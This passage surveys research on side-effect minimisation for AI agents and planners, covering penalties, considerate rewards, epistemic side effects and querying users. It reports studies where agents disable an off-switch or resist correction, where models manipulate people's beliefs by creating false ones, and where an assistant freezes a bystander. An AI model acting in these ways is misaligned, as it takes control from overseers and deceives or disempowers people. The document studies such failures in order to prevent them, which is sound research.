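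"Doing nothing" can be hard to define. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes within seconds, so a stepwise inaction baseline doesn't penalise the agent for spilling coffee over the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 using road-following as the baseline, but they saw no general way to define such a policy for every task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related idea from a blog post by Kosoy, in which the reference is an agent that hands every decision to a human. Kosoy's reference is for judging how well an agent performs, but it would also suit the car example, since a human driver would presumably follow the road.

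### Measuring what the agent can no longer do

A count of changed facts depends on how the modeller divided up the world. Researchers in reinforcement learning mostly measure lost possibilities instead. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, and γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

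The simplest penalty is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one egg has no reason to spare the vases. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging the loss over all possible states:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Suppose a room holds ten vases, the robot could break any combination of them, and γ = 1. Breaking one vase makes the half of all states in which that vase is whole unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second adds 0.25 and a third adds 0.125. The measure distinguishes one broken vase from several, but the tenth adds only about 0.001. Computing it exactly also takes a lot of processing, because it needs the reachability of every state from every other, which is about 1.1 trillion pairs with 20 fluents.

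Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. The penalty for action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could earn under auxiliary function i if it took action a and then acted as well as possible. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

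where Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, nothing). If an action lowers some of these totals and raises none, and their sum falls from 100 to 80, then with λ = 0.67 the agent loses about 0.13. The auxiliary functions don't have to include what the user wants. Turner and colleagues' reasoning is that abilities tend to rise and fall together: spilled paint hinders every objective that needs a clean floor, probably including the true one.

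The penalty counts gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch increases the agent's ability to earn almost any reward, which a penalty on losses alone wouldn't cover. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about improvements. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction but penalises only losses.

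The future-task reward, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, gives the agent a bonus for what it could still do next:

bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps that task would take from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before that. In the paper, each task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely. The sum resembles Klassen and colleagues' goal score, but *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that both this method and attainable utility preservation protect only the agent's own options.

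On its own, this bonus encourages interference, since a robot that has taken the sushi can still do tasks that involve sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents attempt the future task, and the bonus depends on the slower of the two:

E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

In the reference agent's case, the customer has eaten the sushi, so that agent can never finish a task that needs it. The real agent then earns nothing for that task whether it takes the sushi or not. Under Krakovna and colleagues' formal test, there is no interference incentive if no policy earns a higher bonus than doing nothing. They prove that their method passes this test when outcomes are certain. In that case, the method also gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

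### Results on small grids

The main experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used gridworlds, in which an agent moves one square at a time among a few objects. In the 2018 tests, an agent using relative reachability with γ below 1 took the sushi when the baseline was the starting state, and put the vase back when the baseline was inaction from the start. It did neither with stepwise inaction. However, Krakovna and colleagues set β separately for each test, choosing the value that scored best on a hidden measure of the behaviour they wanted, and a real user wouldn't have that score.

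Turner and colleagues' 2019 tests included the off-switch. An agent passed if it achieved the best available outcome.

| Method | Crate not stuck in a corner | Person not hit | Off-switch left alone | Rescued vase not put back | Pallet not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
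| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The agents with a penalty had a perfect model of the grid and planned nine steps ahead. A model-free version of attainable utility preservation failed the off-switch test because it compared outcomes only one step ahead and so missed most of the effect of avoiding shutdown. This is encouraging for planners, which have a model by definition. The auxiliary rewards were random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. But when λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the run and all the auxiliary rewards.

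In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β that still let the agent finish its task, which a real user could do too. The future-task agent took the sushi in every run without a baseline and in none with one. In a box-pushing puzzle with two boxes, it caused no side effects, while an ordinary agent caused two per run. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but an agent that used a neural network to estimate the bonus averaged 1.04 side effects, compared with three for the ordinary agent.

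### Keeping options open until the objective is known

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) offer a justification for preserving random abilities as a way to protect what a particular user cares about. In their model, a person has a true reward function R, and the agent knows only a probability distribution over what R might be. At some later time the person reveals R, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as possible. They ask what the agent should do while it waits.

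If the person reveals R with the same probability p at every step, the agent should act as though each state s were worth

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)]

and should multiply its usual discount factor by 1 − p. E[R(s)] is how good the state is on average across the possible objectives. V_R(s) is the most the agent could earn from s onwards if R turned out to be the true objective, and the formula averages this too. If the agent expects to wait ten steps, p is 0.1. A broken vase lowers V_R for every objective that involves the vase, so the agent has a reason to avoid breaking it before knowing whether the owner cares. If the agent never expects to learn more, p is close to zero and only its present best guess matters.

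The proof makes strong assumptions. The agent sees the whole state, and it learns nothing about R until the person reveals all of it at once. Someone has to supply the distribution over objectives. The agent's actions can't affect when the person reveals R, so the proof doesn't cover agents that avoid correction. Turner and colleagues warn that in a shared environment, an agent that tries to keep its own options open may stop people from correcting it.

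The result doesn't solve the problem of interference either. Turner and colleagues note that the 2020 future-task reward without a baseline is roughly a special case of their formula, and the agent with that reward took the sushi. Another form of their formula subtracts what the agent could have achieved after doing nothing, but this amount is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the choice. The argument gives an agent a reason to keep its own options open, but no reason to let other people close them, unless the distribution over objectives already reflects what those people want. Turner and colleagues did not derive any existing penalty from their model, and they describe the choice of baseline as "more of an art than a science".

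They also tested attainable utility preservation by revealing the objective after ten steps. Across 1,000 random objectives, it beat an agent without a penalty 78 per cent of the time in the crate grid, but only 49 per cent of the time in the grid with a person. It did far better in both grids when the true objective included a penalty for the side effect, which is to be expected because the method was designed to pass those tests.

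### What a symbolic planner would need

In STRIPS, the starting state and the state that would result if the robot never acted are the same baseline, because under the frame assumption every fact stays the same when the robot does nothing. To distinguish the two baselines, the planner needs a model of outside events and a way to simulate them without the robot acting.

Planning languages have long been able to describe such events. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2011) sets out PDDL+, which adds events and continuous processes to the agent's actions. PDDL+ also has "timed initial literals" for predictable changes, such as the post arriving at nine. The modeller writes an event much like an action, but the environment triggers it. Since a PDDL+ plan lists only what the agent does, the planner can get the baseline by simulating an empty plan.

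Some models make it harder to predict what would have happened anyway. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes "implicit-event" models, which include outside events in the effects of the agent's own actions. A planner can get a baseline from such a model only if the model has a "wait" action whose effects include the right events. A model learned from the records of a robot that never waits may well lack that action.

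If events are certain, the planner can simulate the empty plan once, continuing past the time when the robot will finish. It could then reuse Klassen and colleagues' compilation for changed facts, replacing each fluent's initial value with its value in that simulation. Stepwise inaction takes more computation because its baseline depends on the plan, so the planner has to simulate a pause after every step of every plan it considers.

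Chance events also complicate the comparison. In a delivery problem from *Solving Relational MDPs with Exogenous Events and Additive Rewards* (2013), a customer visits each shop with probability 0.4 at every step and empties its shelves. If the planner simulates one step with the truck and one without it, and draws the customers separately, there is a 48 per cent chance that a given shop will have a customer in one simulation but not the other. The planner would then attribute these chance differences to the truck. Krakovna and colleagues argue for comparing runs in which the same chance events occur, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

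Work on harm from medical treatments runs into the same difficulty, since nobody can observe how one patient would have fared under two treatments. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm as doing worse under the chosen action than under an alternative. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) objects that even a perfect randomised experiment can only put bounds on how often this happens, and that the definition can rank options in a circle. Suppose three routes damage different numbers of objects on three equally likely kinds of day:

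| Route | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Route A does less damage than route B on two days out of three, B does less than route C on two out of three, and C does less than A on two out of three. A planner can avoid this cycle by scoring every route against the same baseline.

Other recent work adapts these ideas to agents that know less about their surroundings. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends attainable utility preservation to agents that see only part of the state. It uses "do nothing" only to calculate the penalty, so doing nothing needn't be an action available to the agent. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) criticise the original method because it requires the best attainable total for every auxiliary reward, has no principled way to choose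 λ and gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Their version for language-model agents replaces those totals with scores from separate evaluators and adjusts λ as the agent works.

Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, raise broader objections to all three methods. The agents have to learn their values by exploring, and nothing protects the surroundings while they do. A planner with a ready-made model avoids that problem, but errors still build up in long simulations. These errors are worst when the outcome is compared with inaction from the start, because the simulated world drifts further from the real one the longer the robot works. The methods also discourage large changes, whether good or bad.

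Schimpf and Fluri also found a case in which the future-task reward stops working. In their example, a hostile AI would destroy most of the world if the agent did nothing, but a house fire causes the same problem. Suppose a robot puts out a fire that would otherwise have burned the house down. The imaginary reference agent is left with a burned-down house and can't complete any task that involves it, so the real robot earns no bonus for keeping anything in the house intact. It could break every vase without losing any reward. With stepwise inaction, the vases would be protected again as soon as the fire was out.

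## Counting effects on other people's prospects and beliefs

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) adds to the robot's reward an estimate of how well other agents can expect to do after the robot has finished. By contrast, relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward protect only the robot's own options, and goal-preserving plans treat other agents' goals as either reachable or not.

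### A reward that includes other people

Their measure is a value function V(s), the total reward that someone can expect to collect from state s onwards by following their usual policy. Since the robot may not know who comes next or what they will want, it has a set of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. The others act only after the robot reaches a terminal state, where its own run ends. Until then, the robot's reward for each step is α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′), where r₁ is the reward for its own task. On the last step the reward is

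α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

Here γ is the discount factor and F(s′) summarises the others' prospects in the final state. The weights α₁ and α₂, which Alamdari and colleagues call caring coefficients, set the balance between the robot's task and everyone else. They define F in three ways:

| Version | F(s′) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Σ P(V) · V(s′) | Rewards the robot for helping as well as for not harming |
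| Worst case | The lowest V(s′) with P(V) above 0 | Protects whoever would do worst |
| Losses only | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Gives no credit for improving on the initial state s₀ |

Suppose there is an even chance that the owner of the robot's house will want to put flowers in the vase, which would be worth 4 to the owner. The kitchen route takes the robot one extra move and preserves an expected value of 2 for the owner. If α₁ and γ are both 1, the robot should take that route whenever α₂ is above 0.5.

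The three versions can lead to different choices. In one of the paper's gridworlds, six agents with separate entrances all want to play with a doll, and the first agent must decide where to leave it. If the first agent considers the expected return, it leaves the doll near the majority. If it considers the worst case, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. If it counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it was, because any move would make agent 6 worse off. A method based on the future-task reward leaves the doll at the first agent's own door.

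### What considerate agents did in the gridworlds

The main comparison used four kitchen tasks. In each pair below, the first number is the extra steps the robot took and the second is the extra steps the next person needed.

| Task | Robot's own reward only | Robot assumes the next user is itself | Robot considers the actual next user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
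| Salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, the robot only has to shut the fridge to keep the remaining food from spoiling, and considering its own future is enough to make it do so. In the peanut task, the next cook has an allergy. A robot that imagines itself as the next cook wipes the kitchen down, but only a robot that considers the actual next cook takes the two steps needed to disinfect it. In the salt task, a tall robot that plans for itself puts the salt on the top shelf. In the cookie task, the robot preheats an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next person two steps.

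Raising α₂ doesn't always help. In another gridworld, two agents need the only key to a factory, one after the other. With α₂ at zero, the first agent leaves with the key. With a small positive value, it returns the key and loses little or no reward. At higher values, it also carries materials for the second agent, which reduces its own reward so much that the average reward of the two falls.

Giving each person a separate weight creates trade-offs between them. In one example, an agent loses 20 whenever somebody walks through its garden, which lies on the shortest path to the exit. The robot walks through the garden if it gives this agent a weight of 0, and around it if the weight is 1. At a weight of 10, it builds a fence to keep the next walker out too, incurring a penalty of 50. The fence prevents a loss that the robot now counts as 200, but it also forces that walker to take a longer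 path.

In nearly all these experiments, Alamdari and colleagues gave the robot the correct value function, and in the doll example they gave it a small set of possibilities. The results therefore show what a robot could do with good estimates, but not how it would get them. They warn that a wrong distribution could make the robot's behaviour harmful. Different people's rewards may also be on very different scales, and there is no agreed way to convert between them.

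The formula can even discourage the robot from finishing. If the others' prospects are negative, as they are when they lose a point at every step, the robot can avoid that penalty by never reaching a terminal state. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the expected-return version if there is no discounting, every step of the robot's own task has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish.

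Their follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), suggests but doesn't test ways to combine the interests of people who disagree. The robot could give more weight to people with worse prospects, or use a voting method to combine the value functions within a group.

### Side effects on what people know

A plan can leave every object undamaged and still cause trouble by changing what someone knows or believes. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change to anyone's knowledge or beliefs that the objective didn't explicitly specify. The paper counts a belief as knowledge only if it is true, so a robot that moves the dishes while nobody is looking destroys the owner's knowledge of where they are without changing the owner's beliefs.

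They distinguish three kinds:

- A false belief. The robot may say something untrue, do something that an onlooker misinterprets, or change the world unseen. If it eats the cake in the fridge, the owner still expects cake after dinner.
- Ignorance. If the robot changes a password, the account's owner no longer knows how to log in.
- A true belief that does harm. An assistant may reveal a surprise party, or correctly tell someone that the shopping centre is open when that person doesn't know about the infection spreading there.

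After the robot rearranges the cupboards, the owner has a false belief about where the dishes are. After finding the old cupboard empty, the owner no longer holds that belief but still doesn't know where they are. McIlraith (2023), in a talk also called *Epistemic Side Effects*, argues that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because nobody can inspect another person's mind.

To account for a person's beliefs, Klassen and colleagues replace V(s) in the considerate reward with V(h, s), where h is everything the person has observed. These observations determine which cupboard the person will open, and what happens then depends on the state.

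The test uses a kitchen where the person can't see into closed cupboards or watch the robot. The utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both and doesn't know which the person will want. The table shows how much reward the person lost.

| Situation | Robot's own reward only | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot models what the person sees |
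|---|---|---|---|
| The person wants the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The person wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The person wants the dishes and checks only one cupboard | Task impossible | 0 | 0 |
| Knocking over a sign hides a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard reveals food that has gone off | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The robot in the first column leaves everything in the corner because that is quickest. The second puts everything on the right, which would be the most convenient place if the person could see it there. The third gives up four extra points of its own reward to put each item back where the person will look.

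A planner that counted changed facts would probably also do well in all five cases, since returning the dishes, leaving the sign up and shutting the cupboard all preserve or restore the initial state. The two approaches would differ if the robot couldn't restore that state. If the old cupboard had collapsed, for example, the robot would have to predict where the owner would look next, or tell the owner where the dishes were.

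This method penalises a false belief only if the person who holds it loses reward by acting on it, so a harmless deception adds no penalty.

### Beliefs as facts in a planning model

A symbolic planner can represent the beliefs themselves. *Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, 2023) uses a method that gives each belief its own fluent. Alongside "the dishes are in the corner cupboard", the model has "the owner believes that the dishes are in the corner cupboard" and "the owner considers it possible that they are". Moving the dishes can then have the conditional effect of changing the owner's belief if the owner is in the room. All these fluents describe the world from one agent's point of view, here the robot's, so the fluents about the owner represent what the robot believes the owner believes.

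The number of fluents the planner needs grows quickly. Twenty ordinary facts and their negations make 40 statements. Each of three people may believe each statement or consider it possible, which adds 240 more statements. The planner needs two fluents for each of these 280 statements, one for the robot believing it and one for the robot considering it possible, for a total of 560. Adding what people believe about one another's beliefs could raise the total to 3,440.

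The paper defines four types of preference, which here concern the statement "the dishes are in the corner cupboard":

| Type | Condition |
|---|---|
| Truth | The dishes are there and the owner believes it |
| Misconception | The dishes are not there but the owner believes they are |
| Oblivious | The owner hasn't ruled out that they are there |
| Conscious | The owner believes they are there, whether or not they are |

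The planner treats each preference as a weighted soft goal. One compilation turns the belief problem into an ordinary planning problem with conditional effects. Keyder and Geffner's method then turns the preferences into action costs. Klassen and colleagues prove that an optimal plan for the compiled problem with preferences corresponds to an optimal plan for the original.

The tests used two standard puzzles in which agents walk between rooms and make announcements, some of them false. The planner had 30 seconds to search, although total times could be longer. These are the results for truth preferences. At most half of these preferences can be satisfied, because nobody can correctly believe both a statement and its negation.

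| Puzzle and number of other agents | Plan length without → with preferences | Time without → with preferences | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 3 | 5 → 6 | 0.36 → 0.35 s | 2 of 6 |
| Corridor, 7 | 5 → 8 | 3.7 → 14.8 s | 5 of 14 |
| Grapevine, 4 | 4 → 11 | 4.7 → 37.5 s | 15 of 32 |
| Grapevine, 8 | 4 → 19 | 31.1 → 61.2 s | 63 of 128 |

The last plan is almost five times as long as the one that only achieves the goal. In another puzzle with eight agents, the planner satisfied 37 truth preferences, but a longer search showed that this wasn't the best possible. None of the tests included beliefs about other people's beliefs.

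Every preference had a weight of 1, including those for misconceptions, so in those runs the planner favoured plans that spread false beliefs. A safe robot would need a negative weight on misconceptions. But a robot with a general preference for truth might report every spoon it moved and would give away the surprise party.

### Idealised minds and conflicting interests

The belief model uses a standard logic in which people believe everything that follows from their beliefs and never contradict themselves. Real people miss obvious inferences, hold inconsistent views and forget where they put things. The model also leaves out "or", to keep the computation manageable. It can represent an owner who thinks the dishes could be in either of two cupboards, but not one who is sure they are in one of the two.

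A robot could model people's beliefs perfectly and still not know which ones it may change. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen and colleagues point out that people accept some deceptions, such as parents telling their children about the tooth fairy, and that people in the same house may want different things.

How often helping one person reduces another's control depends on the assistant's objective. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help one user in a grid world shared with a bystander. They measured the bystander's control by how strongly the bystander's actions influenced later states, which doesn't require knowing the bystander's goals. Compared with an assistant that moved at random, the trained one reduced the bystander's control in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on its objective and abilities. The highest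 figure came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander. In 106 layouts where an assistant had reduced the bystander's control, they tried an objective that counted both people equally. This increased the bystander's control in 52 per cent of those layouts, but the user earned less reward.

Avoiding damage can also conflict with helping someone. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, an agent has to smash a vat to free a person trapped inside. In the basic version of this task, an agent with only a side-effect penalty rescued 0.3 per cent of the people, while one that also estimated their wellbeing rescued 99.8 per cent. The second agent based its estimate on its own experience of being trapped, which works only if the other person's situation resembles the agent's.

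### Estimates from language models

In 2023, Klassen and colleagues hoped that a learned model could replace handwritten assumptions about beliefs, and suggested asking a language model what people would believe in a given situation. Researchers have since tested how reliable such answers are.

In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate a story into PDDL and a symbolic program to record, by fixed rules, what each character has seen and heard. The language model then answered questions using that record. On one set of household stories, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.4 to 88.3 per cent, while people scored 82.5. When GPT-4o also had to write the rules, it scored only 74.9. The researchers inspected 40 remaining errors across two benchmarks and found that 27 were mistakes in reasoning from a correct record.

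Newer models need less help tracking people's beliefs. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, gave models complete accounts of events in a simulated house and asked where each person believed objects were. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 99.4 per cent of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 94.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 71.2. Claude's errors are directly relevant to the cupboards. It was wrong 35.7 per cent of the time when a belief should have stayed the same because the person had seen nothing new, but only 7.6 per cent of the time when a belief should have changed. When the researchers specified which information each person had received, Claude's overall accuracy rose to 92.3 per cent.

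A correct estimate of people's beliefs doesn't guarantee a good plan. In a scheduling task, Claude inferred everybody's beliefs correctly but produced the best plan from the relevant person's point of view in only 67.9 per cent of cases, while Gemini did so in every case.

Language models' estimates of people's interests are harder to check, because no simulator records what people want. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) had language models write the reactions of everyone affected by a household robot's possible actions, and used these to label the value each action served. Ten vision-language models, asked to choose among the actions, tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy, which a robot puts at risk when it reveals something true. When the instructions named a value that conflicted with a model's usual preference, the model chose the wrong action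 80 per cent of the time on average.

A planner that can predict beliefs can also manipulate them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs, true or false, by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of the tasks, more often than the human participants. All the models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, probably because creating a false belief requires keeping the character from seeing what really happened.

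## Asking the user which changes are allowed

A robot that can't reliably predict what people want can ask them. But a detailed model may contain hundreds of facts, and few owners would answer a question about each one before the robot starts work. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for the few questions whose answers would change what the robot does. In their 2018 paper, the robot already has a safe plan and asks one question to try to find a better one. In a 2020 follow-up, it starts without a safe plan and keeps asking until it finds one or proves that none exists.

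### Free, locked and unknown features

In both papers, the user regards every feature of the surroundings as either free, meaning the robot may change it, or locked. The robot knows that some features are free, such as its own location, and that others are locked, such as the state of a priceless vase. It doesn't know the status of the rest, and it treats each of them as locked unless the user, when asked, says it is free.

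The robot then looks for a safely-optimal policy, the best policy that never enters a state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed. It can find one with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum under linear constraints. The program solves for x(s, a), the number of times the robot can expect to be in state s and take action a, with later visits counting for less:

maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), subject to

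- Σ x(s′, a′) = γ Σ x(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) + [1 if s′ is the initial state, otherwise 0], for every state s′
- x(s, a) = 0, for every action a and every state s in which a locked or unknown feature has changed

The first constraint ensures that the robot acts in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The second keeps the robot out of every forbidden state. To turn the solution into a policy, the robot divides x(s, a) by the sum of x over all actions in s, which gives the probability of taking action a there.

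This rule applies throughout the journey, so the robot can't open an unknown door even if it would shut the door afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest an extra category of "revertible" features, which the robot may change as long as it restores them by the end. The program can also become very large, with more than five million variables for 20 two-valued features and five actions.

### Which features are worth asking about

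Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a carpet and makes it dirty. The robot could instead go through a door that is already open, push box 1 or box 2 aside, and open door 2. It could also walk round the boxes and open door 2, which takes longer. The building also has a third box and a third door, and the robot doesn't know which of these things it may disturb.

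It would never move box 3 or open door 3, whatever the user said about the other features, because some other route is always at least as good. Asking about box 3 or door 3 would waste the user's time. Zhang and colleagues call a policy dominating if it is safely optimal for some division of the unknown features into free and locked. They call a feature relevant if some dominating policy changes it. Here the relevant features are the carpet, box 1, box 2 and door 2.

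A brute-force search for the dominating policies would solve the linear program for every possible division, and the three boxes, three doors and carpet allow 128 divisions. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm starts with nothing locked, finds the best policy, and records which unknown features it changes. It then locks combinations of those features and solves the problem again, adding any newly relevant features.

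It can skip many combinations. The carpet route is the best of all and changes only the carpet, so it remains the best whenever the carpet is free, even if everything else is locked. One calculation therefore covers eight of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features.

| Features locked | Best route | Unknown features it changes | Other combinations settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Across the carpet | Carpet | 7 |
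| Carpet | Past box 1 | Box 1, door 2 | 1 |
| Carpet, box 1 | Past box 2 | Box 2, door 2 | 0 |
| Carpet, door 2 | None | – | 3 |
| Carpet, box 1, box 2 | Round the boxes | Door 2 | 0 |

The algorithm solves five cases and prunes 11. Zhang and colleagues prove that it still finds every dominating policy.

In the house from the earlier sections, the vase is relevant because the corridor is shorter than the kitchen route, so the robot would take the corridor and break the vase if it were allowed to. If the corridor were longer than the kitchen route, the robot would not need to ask about the vase.

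### One question about several features

In the 2018 paper, the robot may question its user once, before it moves, about at most k features. It might ask whether it may move box 1 and whether it may move box 2, and the user answers each separately. The robot must choose which features to ask about without knowing how likely each answer is.

Let C be the unknown features that the user would really allow the robot to change. After asking about the features in Q, the robot may change only those that are in both Q and C. Write u(Q, C) for the value of its best policy at that point. The maximum regret of asking about Q is

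MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

where Q′ is any other question of the same size. This is the most the robot could lose by having asked the wrong question. The minimax-regret question is the one for which this worst-case loss is smallest.

Suppose the carpet route takes 6 moves, the route past box 1 takes 10, the route past box 2 takes 11 and the route round the boxes takes 14. Suppose also that a detour of 20 moves changes nothing the robot is unsure about. The robot can ask about two features.

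| Question | Worst case for it | Moves after asking it | Moves after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door 2 | Only box 1 and door 2 are free | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Carpet and box 1 | Only box 1 and door 2 are free | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Carpet and box 2 | Only box 1 and door 2 are free | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Any two of box 1, box 2 and door 2 | Only the carpet is free | 20 | 6 | 14 |

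The robot should ask about the carpet and door 2 rather than the carpet and a box, because permission to move a box is useless without permission to open the door.

In Zhang and colleagues' search for the best question, an imaginary opponent picks the answers that make the current question look worst. If the robot first considers asking about box 1 and door 2, the opponent replies that only the carpet is free. The robot adds the carpet to its pool of features and rejects every other question that leaves out the carpet, because the same reply would defeat those questions too. It then tries the remaining pairs from its pool of three features. The opponent's replies to these pairs involve only features already in the pool, so the search ends after three of the six possible questions. A theorem guarantees that no question that includes a feature outside the pool is better.

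The experiments used a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, and the robot didn't know which it could walk on. Carpets carried the lowest penalty for crossing, and a carpet-free path ran along the edge, so the robot always had a safe route. In 1,500 trials, the search always found a minimax-regret question. The researchers timed the brute-force method only for questions about one, two or three carpets, because its running time grew so fast.

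A greedy method builds the question by adding the features of whichever policy offers the largest gain. It was faster than the full search but worse for questions of moderate size. The gap was widest when all ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four, which allows 210 possible questions. The greedy method can concentrate too much on the best route. In a small example from Zhang and colleagues' slides, its question has a worst-case regret of 10, compared with 1 for the best question.

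Guarding against the worst case may seem excessive when the robot has some idea of what the user will say, so the researchers also tried giving each feature a probability of being free and measuring the average regret. The choice of method made little difference when that probability was very low or close to 1, but their search beat the greedy method in between.

Taking shortcuts in the search may lead the robot to ask a less useful question, but it doesn't make the robot less safe, because the robot still changes only what the user has said it can.

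### When the robot knows no safe way to begin

If every route changes something unknown, as in the house when someone locks the dining room, the robot has no safe policy to improve. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers this case. The robot asks about one feature at a time and can use each answer to choose the next question. It stops when it has found a safe policy or proved that none exists, and if none exists, it tells the user that it can't do the job safely. The linear program has an added constraint that the robot must reach the goal, since standing still would otherwise count as safe. The robot starts with a probability that each feature is free, and it tries to minimise the expected number of questions.

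In the main example, the robot has two routes. Both require it to open a door, and then one crosses a red rug and the other a blue rug. The robot can settle the matter by solving either of two set-cover problems, which involve picking items so that every group on a list contains at least one of them.

| To prove that | Groups | The robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| no safe route exists | {door, red rug}, {door, blue rug} | a locked feature in every group |
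| a safe route exists | {door}, {red rug, blue rug} | a free feature in every group |

Each group in the top row contains the features that one route changes. If every route changes a locked feature, the robot can't use any of the routes. Locking all the features in a bottom-row group would block every route, but freeing any one of those features would leave a route open. Zhang and colleagues take this idea from work on linear programs with contradictory constraints, where such a group is called an irreducible infeasible set. In ordinary set cover, one picks the items, but the robot can't choose whether the door is free. It can only ask the user and see which of the two proofs the answer advances.

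Suppose the door is free with probability 0.5 and each rug with probability 0.6. An obvious rule is to take the route most likely to be safe and ask first about its likeliest feature, which means starting with a rug. If the red rug is free, the robot then asks about the door and is done after two questions. If it isn't, the robot asks about the blue rug, and also about the door if the blue rug is free. The expected number of questions is

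0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 2.24

It is better to ask about the door first. If the door is locked, the robot can stop at once. If it is free, the robot asks about one rug, and about the other only if the first is locked:

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7

The set-cover heuristic finds this order without comparing complete sequences of questions. It scores each feature by adding two products. The first is the probability that the feature is free times the share of the remaining bottom-row groups that contain it. The second is the probability that the feature is locked times the share of the remaining routes that use it. The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and each rug scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5.

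This heuristic can still choose badly when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the door is free with probability 0.9 and each rug with probability 0.1, the robot will probably prove that no safe route exists, so it should start by asking about the rugs. The heuristic starts with the door instead and needs 2.71 questions on average. A slower heuristic, which also estimates how likely each outcome is and how many more questions each proof would take, needs 2.09.

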